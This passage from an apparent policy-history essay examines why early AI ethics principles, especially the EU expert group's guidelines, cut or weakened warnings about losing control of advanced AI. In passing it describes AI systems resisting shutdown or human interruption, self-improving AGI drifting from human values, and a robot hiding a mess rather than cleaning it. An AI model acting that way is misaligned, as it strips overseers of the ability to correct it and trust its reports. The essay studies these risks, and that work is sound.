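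Members remained interested in control. The adopted resolution calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", and asks for research into "possible long-term risks". Delvaux's draft contained neither request. The Parliament thus asked for more precautions while giving less of the reason for them. The draft and the resolution are both at step 3 because the resolution still mentions AI more intelligent than people. The scale is too coarse to show the changes between the two texts.

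### The same people, two kinds of text

Several companies whose lists omitted these risks had senior staff at the Asilomar conference. Conn names Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and Francesca Rossi of IBM among its scientific organisers. All three founders of DeepMind attended, as did Google's Kent Walker, who spoke on a panel about law.

IBM is the clearest case. Two of its senior scientists, Rossi and Guruduth Banavar (chief science officer for cognitive computing), signed the Asilomar principles, which required planning for existential risk, and gave the Future of Life Institute comments on them. Rossi called value alignment, the principle that highly autonomous systems should have goals that match human values, "the one closest to my heart". Banavar chose the principle on privacy. In the same month, IBM published its cognitive era principles, in which it denied that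 AI systems would attain independent agency.

DeepMind is nearly as strong an example. Its founders discussed human-level AI and superintelligence on stage at Asilomar. The group photograph also includes Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, who launched DeepMind Ethics & Society later that year with principles that reach only step 1. DeepMind had also helped found the Partnership on AI, whose tenets stop at step 2. Attending is weaker evidence than signing, and since each principle needed only 90% support, a few guests could have voted against any given one.

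These overlaps are stronger evidence that companies knew about these risks than the signatures on the mild 2015 open letter, because the Asilomar participants discussed and voted on sentences about catastrophe in a list of principles. Companies that wrote lists afterwards had a model to copy, and a senior person at each of Microsoft, Google, IBM and DeepMind had seen it. People in communications or legal departments who never spoke to the scientists may have drafted the companies' lists. If so, they failed to ask colleagues who already knew about the subject.

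Researchers signed the Asilomar principles as individuals, while a company's list commits the company. Banavar could endorse a sentence about existential risk without IBM having to explain to customers why it appeared beside a product.

### What set the exceptions apart

| Text | Who took part | What became of the disputed passage | Did the issuer aim to build AGI? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | Invited researchers and executives, many of them concerned with existential risk | Kept, with at least 90% support | No | 4 |
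| OpenAI Charter | OpenAI, with outside feedback | Any dispute is unknown | Yes | Between 3 and 4 |
| Beijing principles | Universities, research institutes and an industry league | Any dispute is unknown | No | 3 |
| IEEE drafts | Topic committees, one of them for AGI | Kept in two drafts, absent in 2019 | No | 3 |
| European Parliament resolution | Elected members | Largely cut in committee | No | 3 |
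| DeepMind's principles | A company research unit | Any dispute is unknown | Yes | 1 |
| The ten other company lists | Companies and their associations | Any dispute is unknown | No | 1 or 2 |

The aim of building AGI only partly explains which early lists named these risks. Four of the five that did came from organisations without that aim, while DeepMind, which was founded to develop AGI, published one of the emptiest lists. The aim may still explain the form of OpenAI's promise, because only an organisation competing to build AGI can offer to stop competing.

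Participation in the drafting fits the cases better. In at least four of the five, someone who already took the long-term danger seriously had a formal role, as conference host, lead author, committee member or, in the Parliament, the member in charge. Microsoft and IBM employed such people too, but their lists still omitted these risks. Such people apparently needed a role in writing the document itself. This is only a guess about the lists that omitted the risks, because how Microsoft and IBM divided the work is not public.

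How a group settled disputes also mattered, but requiring broad agreement did not by itself exclude catastrophic risk. At Asilomar, the sentences on catastrophe passed a 90% threshold, while a European Parliament committee that needed only a majority voted down a similar sentence. The two groups differed more in their members than in their rules. The institute had chosen the Asilomar participants partly for their interest in the long-term future of AI, whereas the public had elected members of the Parliament for other reasons. The IEEE avoided having to settle such disputes for two drafts by not requiring the whole organisation to agree on each chapter.

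Five texts are a very small sample, and they are not independent. Musk helped pay for the Asilomar conference and had co-founded OpenAI. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, attended the conference fifteen months before the Charter appeared. Zeng had studied the Charter before drafting the Beijing principles. The features in the table also tend to occur together, because organisers who worry about superintelligence invite others who do and give the subject time on the programme. A list written by AI safety researchers for a company with no interest in AGI would help separate these influences, but none of the five is known to be such a list.

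## How did drafting by consensus remove or weaken the subject?

A committee that needs all its members to agree can drop a subject that most of them want to keep. The best-documented case is the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In December 2018 the group published draft ethics guidelines with a section on long-term dangers, including AGI that stops sharing human values as it improves itself. The final version, published less than four months later, had only a short, general passage and a footnote on the subject.

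### Fifty-two members, nine months

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it for two reports, one with voluntary ethics guidelines and one with policy and investment recommendations. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group's work for the Commission, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission chose 52 experts from 28 countries, drawn from universities, civil society and business. It included companies because they would have to put the guidelines into practice.

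In *No red lines*, published in English by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With lobbying associations included, industry had 26 members, half the group. The reporters found just four ethicists, along with ten organisations that defend consumers or civil rights. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told the reporters that industry dominated the group. SAP, whose own principles had gone no further than general safety, had three links to the group: its AI expert, the lobbying association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

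The group's 52 members had six months to produce a draft and three more to finish it, while also preparing the second report. Smuha notes that another Commission expert group, on digital change and the labour market, also had nine months but only nine members. Some of the 52 were among the sharpest critics of the timetable.

The rules of procedure required the group to adopt its documents by consensus and to vote only if consensus failed, so no member had a formal veto. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Members agreed to the document as a whole, with a notice on its first page that not all of them necessarily agreed with every statement in it. A majority could have insisted on a vote, but only by risking a public split over voluntary guidelines, whose authority depended largely on the group's unity.

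Smuha presents the consensus rule as a safeguard because no set of members could impose its views on the others. The rule does stop a group from adding a passage over others' objections, but it also gives a few determined members a great deal of power to keep out a passage everyone else wants.

### What the December draft contained

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) ends its opening chapter with five "critical concerns": identification without consent, AI systems that pose as people, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, lethal autonomous weapons, and, in section 5.5, "potential longer-term concerns". The group admitted at the head of the list that its members had not agreed how worrying any of these were. It put a separate notice on section 5.5, calling it "highly controversial", and asked the public for advice.

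In section 5.5, the group said that today's AI works only in particular domains and needs trained people to specify its targets. It also identified some longer-term concerns that it called speculative. They might be very improbable, but the harm could be very high, so the group recommended keeping them in mind and investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. The Asilomar principle on catastrophic risk rests on the same reasoning.

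The group gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, which it feared could create large amounts of suffering in machines. The second was "artificial moral agents", systems that make and act on their own moral judgments, which could make it harder to hold people responsible. The third was AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision.

Footnote 20 explains how this last example could go wrong. An AGI might design a more powerful successor, which would design another. Even if the original designers had carefully built human values into the first system, nothing would guarantee that later systems kept them. A small chance of error at each stage would add up. As an illustration, with figures that are not the group's, if each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its values intact, they would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and a 37% chance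 of surviving a hundred. The footnote ends by recommending that research in this area meet safety conditions and follow the ethics of risk.

The draft belongs near the top of step 3 on the four-step scale. It identifies a form of misalignment more precisely than the OpenAI Charter does, but its recommendations aren't addressed to anyone specific. It also revived a subject that members of the European Parliament had largely removed from their robotics resolution less than two years earlier.

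The group put self-improving AGI beside conscious machines in Section 5.5, which probably made the subject of AGI easier to attack. A member who found machine consciousness absurd had a reason to oppose the whole section, even though an AI system does not need to be conscious to pursue the wrong goals.

### A consultation that reproduced the dispute

The original deadline for public comments was 18 January 2019, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The consultation closed on 1 February with over 500 comments, as the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) records.

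The commenters were split over AGI and artificial moral agents in much the same way as the experts, so their comments did not settle the dispute. Some wanted the group to include these concerns and others wanted it to leave them out. Smuha calls this the most blatant example of contradictory advice from commenters.

One objection came from CEC, an association of European managers. Its *AI ethics guidelines* (2019) called the long-term concerns speculative and opposed any acknowledgement that artificial consciousness was possible. It did not mention self-improving AGI, so the complaint shows how one example could damage the case for the others. The same reply also asked the group to adopt the precautionary principle, under which people should act to prevent serious and irreversible harm even when it is uncertain. That principle is a fairly good argument for keeping section 5.5.

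The Center for Data Innovation, a research institute that promotes policies friendly to data-driven business, complained in its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the whole draft was too negative. It wanted the group to separate speculative concerns from proven ones and not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress". It objected mainly to passages on bias, democracy and the treatment of customers. But a demand for proof is hardest to meet for dangers that have not happened yet, such as an AGI losing its values.

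Other people had different priorities. When Commission officials discussed the draft with churches and humanist associations on 9 January 2019, participants asked about military research, the environment, an individualistic view of human beings and enforcement. Nobody is recorded as raising long-term risks. This was one small meeting, but it suggests that supporters of section 5.5 could not count on much outside support.

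The group acted where the comments agreed. Several people asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Others thought the draft confused ethics with law, so a small task force of lawyers went through the text. The consultation therefore strengthened the passages where people wanted the same changes and left the most divisive one to the members.

### The last meeting and the footnote

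Smuha lists only three meetings after the consultation closed, the last of which ended on 19 March 2019. Smuha writes that AGI and artificial moral agents provoked more discussion than any other topic, and that members debated them until the last hour of that meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were among those risks.

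The guidelines published on 8 April follow that division closely. The main text contains a few general sentences about long-term concerns, which most members accepted. The examples appear only in a footnote, which Klöver and Fanta quote in translation. According to the footnote, some members thought that strong AI, conscious AI, moral agents and superintelligence could be long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

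| | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | Opening chapter, among the critical concerns | Closing section of examples, after the three main chapters |
| The examples | In the main text, each with its own explanatory footnote | Together in one footnote |
| How likely and how serious | Perhaps very improbable, potentially very harmful | Uncertain but high in impact, with many members calling the examples unrealistic |
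| How AGI could go wrong | Its values could be lost as it improves itself | No explanation |
| What to do | Invest in reducing the uncertainty, and make research meet safety conditions | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |

Klöver and Fanta report that the section "disappeared completely", which is too strong. The final version omits the explanation of the concerns but calls for regular assessment, which is arguably a little firmer than the draft's invitation to keep them in mind. Someone who read only the final version would learn that a few experts worried about superintelligence, but not why.

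Both versions reach step 3 because both mention AGI, which makes them another partial exception to Hagendorff's claim.

The group kept its general safeguards. The seven main requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) include human oversight and a fallback plan. Either could help if people lost control of an AI system, but a hospital could meet both by letting doctors overrule a diagnostic program and keeping paper records as a backup.

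### Who removed it?

Klöver and Fanta describe two disputes, and the people on the winning side were not the same in both.

One was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose some. They held workshops and suggested several, including research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Metzinger told the reporters that industry members then pushed the group to delete the term from the entire document. Pachl attributed the deletion mainly to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

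The other was about long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, both threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in the document. They add that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board. This blurs the line between academia and industry, but it is not evidence that Floridi objected on Google's behalf.

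The threat is plausible and would have been powerful. If Dignum and Floridi were among the four ethics experts whom Klöver and Fanta counted, their departure would have removed half the ethicists from a group writing ethics guidelines. But the article does not identify the source for the threat or explain how it ended, and its two main critics of the process, Metzinger and Pachl, had both lost arguments in the group. The examples remained in a footnote, and according to Smuha every member signed and nobody wrote a dissent. Either Dignum and Floridi had objected only to the fuller section, or they accepted the footnote as a compromise.

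The article exaggerates the loss of the long-term section. It also quotes Metzinger's complaint that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable principles, which was only partly true. Metzinger was right that the term "red lines" had gone, but Smuha quotes a passage from the final text stating that some fundamental rights are absolute and that nobody may trade them off against other aims.

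Smuha writes that on the most controversial subjects, including AGI, the divisions between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". She had reason to defend a process she had coordinated, and an official might well prefer not to describe a victory for business. But her account fits Klöver and Fanta's own reporting that a Zalando employee helped to draft the red lines and that two academics led the resistance to section 5.5.

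The companies may still have opposed the section on AGI. Half the members came from industry, so the "many others" in the footnote probably included some industry members. Pachl also recalled that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI in general. There is good evidence that companies opposed red lines, but much weaker evidence that they were the decisive opponents of the section on AGI.

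Metzinger blamed industry for the overall outcome and accused companies of using ethical debate to delay binding rules. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts an April 2019 article in which Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". Near the end of the process, Metzinger had worked on some passages with a Swedish mathematician from outside the group. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, reports that these passages did not get into the final version and shares Metzinger's disappointment, especially over what happened to the material on long-term risks.

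### How a few objections can outweigh a majority

Suppose a committee of ten is writing a list of principles. Six members want to include the sentence "Developers must test whether an advanced AI system could escape human control." Two have no opinion, and the other two think the idea is science fiction and will not sign a document that contains it.

The sentence would pass a committee vote by six to two, but under consensus the chair has to find words that the two opponents can accept. Changing it to "Advanced AI might one day escape human control" removes the duty, and one opponent accepts it. Changing it again to "Developers should consider the long-term effects of AI" removes the danger, and both opponents will sign. The six supporters may think this version is nearly useless, but they prefer it to having no document, so all ten members agree to a sentence that was nobody's first choice.

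A larger group is more likely to include someone who objects strongly to a given passage. If each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 63% in a group of nine (0.95⁹) and about 7% in a group of 52. A passage on privacy to which only one person in a thousand would object strongly would get through the larger group 95% of the time. Real committee members influence one another and strike bargains, so these figures are simplified, but they show why large committees that need consensus produce similar lists, made up of subjects with hardly any strong opponents. At Asilomar, by contrast, organisers required 90% support, a rule that would have let a group of 52 overrule five objectors.

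Another deletion from the EU draft fits this explanation. The draft had five ethical principles, including beneficence, or doing good. The final guidelines have four and omit beneficence, which Smuha names alongside AGI as one of the most disputed subjects. Few people would call "do good" alarmist, so its removal suggests that strong disagreement could get a passage cut whether or not it was frightening.

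It is less certain that the EU group overruled a majority, because the members adopted the guidelines without a vote and there is no count of how many wanted section 5.5. The footnote contrasts "some" members with "many others", which hints that the section's supporters may have been outnumbered. If so, a vote might have removed the subject, as a committee vote in the European Parliament had largely done.

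The need for consensus may even have kept the footnote in. Metzinger, a philosopher, could refuse to sign just as Dignum and Floridi could, and it would have been awkward if he had dissented on the grounds that the group had ignored catastrophic dangers. When both sides can embarrass a group, it will probably settle on a vague sentence that each can tolerate. Consensus is therefore a better explanation for vague wording than for omitting the subject entirely.

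Some other disputed passages shrank less. The members had also failed to agree on covert AI systems and autonomous weapons, but the final guidelines still discuss both. The draft had cited a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 to support the group's position on weapons. The group had no comparable official text on AGI to cite, partly because the Parliament had deleted its own warning. People who wanted to keep section 5.5 had to defend it on its merits, in a group with little time.

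The deadline made compromise more attractive, but the members could get more time when they agreed they needed it. They doubted that their practical checklist was ready, so they persuaded the Commission to let organisations test it until December 2019, and they published a revised version in July 2020. They made no similar arrangement for AGI, where a few more months would probably have helped less because the members disagreed about what was realistic and had no test to settle the question.

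### The OECD, the G20 and UNESCO

The OECD published its AI principles in May 2019, about a month after the EU guidelines. Independent experts and representatives of member states worked on the principles first. The OECD's 36 members and six other governments, including Argentina and Brazil, then adopted them. In June the G20 expressed support for principles drawn from the OECD's. This brought in China and Russia, which had not taken part in the OECD's work.

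This seems at first to fit the consensus explanation. More governments joined at each stage, and the principles they shared were general. Smuha describes the OECD's principles as relatively abstract and less demanding than the EU's, which require, for example, that outsiders be able to audit some AI systems.

But the OECD text is a poor independent test. Several members of the EU group also sat in the OECD's expert group, as did the Commission. The OECD also adopted the EU group's central term, "trustworthy AI". Smuha is not surprised that the two documents largely agree. Shared authors and borrowed ideas may therefore explain some of the similarity between official lists, even if nobody blocked anything.

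The OECD's general heading on safety is also ambiguous evidence, because the experts may have discussed loss of control and failed to agree on it, or may never have raised it. Consensus is a convincing explanation in the EU case because an earlier draft contained the subject, an insider described the dispute, and the final wording was weaker.

The G20 adds little to the test. Its governments endorsed existing principles only a month after the OECD had published them. Reopening the text to add a contested danger would have required fresh negotiations among countries that disagreed about much else. Accepting the list as it stood was far easier, so whatever the OECD's experts and governments had left out was likely to stay out, and this could happen even if nobody at the G20 actively opposed the subject.

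UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had an even harder task, because nearly every country is a member. At the January 2019 meeting with churches and humanist associations, one participant asked about agreement at United Nations level. According to the European Commission, the answer was that this would be ideal but "a consensus might be difficult to reach", and that it might be more practical to work with countries already interested in a common approach.

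UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The consensus explanation implies that governments would agree most easily on points that none of them strongly opposed, which would favour general promises of safety and human oversight over a warning about superintelligence. But consensus could have removed such a warning only if someone had proposed one. Governments that had given superintelligence little thought would have produced much the same text.

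### Lists with a single author

Consensus cannot explain most of the company lists. Satya Nadella published ten rules for AI under his own name, without needing 51 other people to sign them. Google and IBM could adopt any wording their managers approved. A sceptical colleague could have argued against a chief executive who wanted a principle on loss of control, but could not have forced a compromise by threatening to write a dissenting opinion for the Commission.

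Inside a large company, lawyers, communications staff, researchers and product managers may all have to approve a public statement, and a sentence that alarms any of them may be cut. But their objections would come from particular worries, such as a lawsuit or a bad headline, so those worries, rather than the need for consensus, would explain the omission. A chief executive can also overrule a department. The consensus explanation fits better where several companies had to agree, as in the trade association ITI and the Partnership on AI, which both used only general language.

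The EU group's argument over the subject left a warning in the draft guidelines and a footnote in the final version. Most of the company lists contain no such trace, which drafting by consensus would not predict. This may be because companies rarely publish their drafts, or because the people writing the lists never seriously considered including the subject.

The need for consensus also doesn't explain by itself why official texts began to name these dangers in 2023, since committees needed it both before and after that year. It fits the change only if objections had become fewer or weaker. Consensus explains how a few opponents in Brussels could reduce a page of argument to a footnote, but not why they opposed it.

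## Did the drafters leave these risks out because they thought them unfounded?

The simplest explanation is that many drafters thought AGI was very far off or would never exist, so they saw no reason to make promises about it. This would also explain some of the resistance in Brussels, where many members of the EU group called the long-term examples unrealistic and, by one report, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave over them.

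People dismissed the danger for different reasons. Some thought nobody could ever build AGI, which would make a warning about it pointless. Others expected it late in the century, or thought it might be dangerous but that little could be done yet. Evidence from 2016 suggests that a minority of AI researchers thought AGI was impossible and that the milder views were common.

### Official advice in 2016

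In September 2016 a panel of academics and industry researchers published the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. The panel was looking only as far as 2030, so its judgment covered the next fourteen years.

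The Obama White House published its own report a month later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, reproduces the main passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The government committee behind the report described how AI systems might design ever more capable successors, leaving people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

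The committee argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, and it did not claim that they were unfounded. Those policies were to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to pay for research on longer-term capabilities. This was reasonable advice for a government in 2016, but it doesn't carry over well to a company's principles, because what a company would promise depends on whether it takes loss of control seriously. A company that thought the idea absurd would see no point in promising, for example, to stop a project if a system evaded shutdown in testing.

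The committee also reported a consensus among private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. Yet it cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, 24 years later. "Decades" was a fair summary of the typical forecast, but it left out a great deal of disagreement.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017). He did not expect AI to threaten humanity's existence in the foreseeable future and worried that too much attention to an AI apocalypse would distract policymakers from present harms. Many speakers at the White House's first AI conferences had also put short-term concerns ahead of AGI, according to the Future of Life Institute.

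In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage in the report comparing the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that the officials knew this comparison was too modest and wanted to avoid alarming the public. That is a guess about their motives, and it fits poorly with the report's open discussion of human extinction.

### What companies told the White House

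Before writing its report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for advice. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics, the third of which was "the safety and control issues for AI". Respondents could choose which topics to address, in up to 2,000 words. The White House (2016) received 161 responses, which are among the best evidence of what companies were willing to say about safety and control before most of them wrote their principles.

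OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collects the responses. IBM's entry is only a link to an essay, which WRAL TechWire excerpted. The table combines these sources with the passages MIRI selected.

| Respondent | On long-term danger or control | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Many discussions were "speculative" and about "hypothetical questions" | Open research, tangible problems, a more diverse field |
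| IBM | Progress would be gradual because building such systems was still very hard | Systems that help people think and decide |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Fears of rogue AI wrongly assumed that machines could become sentient | Human error and deliberate misuse |
| Internet Association | Did not list safety and control among the topics it addressed | Other topics |
| OpenAI | AI would need to share its users' values "over the very long term" | Early public funding for research |
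| Boeing | AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" | Long-term work on the ethics of AGI |

Google's reply comes closest to supporting the view that drafters thought these risks unfounded, but even Google did not call the danger impossible. It wrote that researchers had many questions to answer before society would face the hypothetical ones. It also recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper its own researchers had co-written. X, Google's sister company, endorsed the same paper and gave one of its examples, a small, harmless case of misalignment in which a cleaning robot covers up a mess instead of removing it. Google's staff thus took misalignment seriously as an engineering problem, while the company set aside its most extreme consequences.

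The Chamber of Commerce rejected a weaker argument than the one researchers were making. Nate Soares of MIRI explained in the same consultation that the concern was misalignment, not machines waking up and rebelling. The confusion was understandable, because other respondents warned about self-aware robots. One member of the public cited *The Terminator* and, a few lines later, imagined a machine that understood it could be turned off and did not want to be. That idea resembles the argument about shutdown in the 2015 research agenda, but a busy official could easily have dismissed it along with the film reference.

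Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US government, made a more careful sceptical case. They argued that practical AI systems were specialised. A self-driving car, they said, would not reason about the global political order, because nobody had an incentive to program it to. Its failures would therefore be "limited, controllable, and repairable". This was a good description of the AI of 2016, but as a forecast it depended on companies continuing to build narrow systems. OpenAI and DeepMind already intended to build general ones, and general-purpose models are now very widely used.

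Some respondents raised concerns about control that did not depend on superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American association of AI researchers, wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. But its reply also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and treated loss of control as a familiar problem with autonomous systems. Columbus Research, a small company in San Diego, feared that a well-meaning researcher might accidentally release a hard-to-stop program onto cloud computers. It suggested monitoring internet traffic for such programs or registering some AI developers. A principle list could have included a sentence about these concerns without mentioning AGI.

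These replies are limited evidence of what the respondents believed. MIRI chose excerpts that discussed safety or long-term outcomes, so they make the subject look more prominent than it was among all 161 replies. Companies were also addressing a government that might regulate them. Google asked for a "cautious and nuanced regulatory approach", and a company could support such a request by calling a danger speculative, whether or not it believed that.

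### A sceptic who wanted the research done

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft doubted that people would lose control of some AI systems. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said in ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. But he and a co-author also argued, as Microsoft reported, that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control even if they consider the danger slight and remote.

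Horvitz, by then also co-chair of the Partnership on AI, gave the subject little space when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2016. His testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), set out challenges under seven headings, including jobs, fairness, privacy and cybersecurity. Under safety, he gave one sentence to fears that AI systems might modify themselves, and added that such concerns pointed to directions for research.

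His example shows how someone could think a danger unlikely, support research on it and still barely mention it in a public statement. Doubt about the danger therefore explains why Microsoft's list did not lead with loss of control, but the subject's complete absence needs a further explanation, such as the list's 75-word length.

### What AI researchers believed

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the AAAI in 2016 and published the results as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He gave them Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Eighty of the 193 fellows answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

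The survey does not support its headline, because Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Three quarters of the respondents expected it eventually. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the case for concern had never depended on superintelligence being close.

Katja Grace and colleagues asked about both subjects in a larger survey that spring, published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years (by about 2061), unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

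The survey then asked researchers to suppose that such machines existed and to assign probabilities to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The survey also presented an argument of Russell's for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought it identified a problem that was at least moderately important, and only 11% said the problem was not real. But 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI.

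Four in five of the researchers contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. The forecasts were also sensitive to wording. When Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the forecast for a 50% chance moved from 45 years away to 122 years away. Neither date deserves much confidence, because such similar questions should have produced similar answers.

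The more common view among experts in 2016 was that the danger was real but distant and not yet urgent. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents thought superintelligence would never come, and about one in nine of Grace's rejected Russell's problem outright. A drafter who consulted several AI researchers would probably have heard some version of the more common view, along with a few firm dismissals.

Grace's team repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted. The date with a 50% chance was now much earlier, at 2047, but the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

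### Does a speculative danger belong in a list of principles?

Hagendorff defends leaving out AGI on the grounds that it is purely speculative. This defence holds only if AGI was speculative and ethics guidelines need not cover speculative technology.

AGI was speculative in the sense that nobody had built it or knew when anyone would, but several organisations were spending money to build it and most surveyed researchers expected something like it eventually. Being speculative is also a doubtful reason to leave a risk out, because principles are supposed to guide technology that does not exist yet. A company can make a conditional promise, such as not to release any system that evades shutdown in its tests, and it loses very little if no such system ever appears. Hagendorff's argument is better as a defence of brevity, since a list that covered every imaginable hazard would be useless. But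 drafters still need a way to choose which hazards to include, and whether a hazard is speculative cannot be the only test.

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them.

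For AI, Price suggests borrowing a standard from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction still amounts to 800 expected deaths. The comparison is rough because airlines fly repeatedly and learn from accidents, while humanity could not learn from its own extinction. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the danger aside bears the heavier burden of proof.

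If a large enough disaster makes even a minuscule probability count, a stranger could demand obedience by inventing a sufficiently terrible threat. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price considers the worry reasonable, but answers that people have to rely on expert judgment to screen out invented threats and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on experts' estimates being at least somewhat reliable.

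Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results. They found forecasts and calculated probabilities throughout, but almost no discussion of the chips, investment, institutions or politics on which any future AI would depend. They argue that precise figures make speculation look objective, and that focusing on remote disasters draws attention away from present harms. Several of the papers rely on Grace's survey for the date of human-level AI, but the survey's two answers are 77 years apart, which is a good reason to be wary of relying on it.

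Price had already partly answered the critics' objection. Engineers had no large trials from which to calculate a reliable probability for the *Challenger* launch either, but they still had to advise for or against it. Decision-makers often have nothing better than rough expert judgment, and doing nothing is also a decision. The objection also counts against confident dismissals. Price's rule lets people ignore the danger only if its probability is about as low as one in ten million, and if nobody can justify a figure of 5%, nobody can justify that one either.

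Bareis and colleagues' argument about attention is more persuasive. A drafter with room for ten principles might reasonably give all ten to harms that were already happening, such as biased sentencing software. That argument is much weaker for a 1,500-word list, and it supports a short mention of catastrophe at least as well as it supports leaving catastrophe out.

### How much does disbelief explain?

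Disbelief in these risks fits the Chamber of Commerce's position and the text in which IBM denied that its systems would gain independent agency. It probably also fits many academics, associations and smaller companies whose drafters had no particular interest in AGI. Schiff and colleagues found that most documents that raised the subject played it down, which is also consistent with disbelief. IBM's case is less clear because Guruduth Banavar, who submitted its reply to the White House, had signed the 2015 open letter and later signed the Asilomar principles.

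The idea that drafters thought these risks unfounded does not fit DeepMind. Its founders had signed the open letter and discussed superintelligence on stage at Asilomar. According to MIRI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute told the White House in 2016 about recent work with DeepMind on preventing an algorithm from resisting human interruption. A company that considered the risk of losing control unfounded would have had little reason to do that work. Yet in 2017, DeepMind's ethics unit published principles that did not mention safety or oversight. OpenAI, whose founders had voiced similar concerns, included those concerns in its Charter.

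Doubts about AGI also cannot explain why the lists omitted mass-casualty misuse. Such misuse does not require AGI, and it worried even Dan Weld, who doubted that superhuman AI was imminent.

A low sense of urgency explains more of the record than disbelief does. It fits Google's reply, Horvitz's testimony, the White House report and the views of researchers who called the problem important but less worth working on at the time. It is also consistent with the change in 2023, when forecasts put human-level AI much sooner than before. But a drafter who thought the danger real but distant could still have included a sentence about it, as the Beijing principles did.

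## How did the division between AI ethics and AI safety shape the lists?

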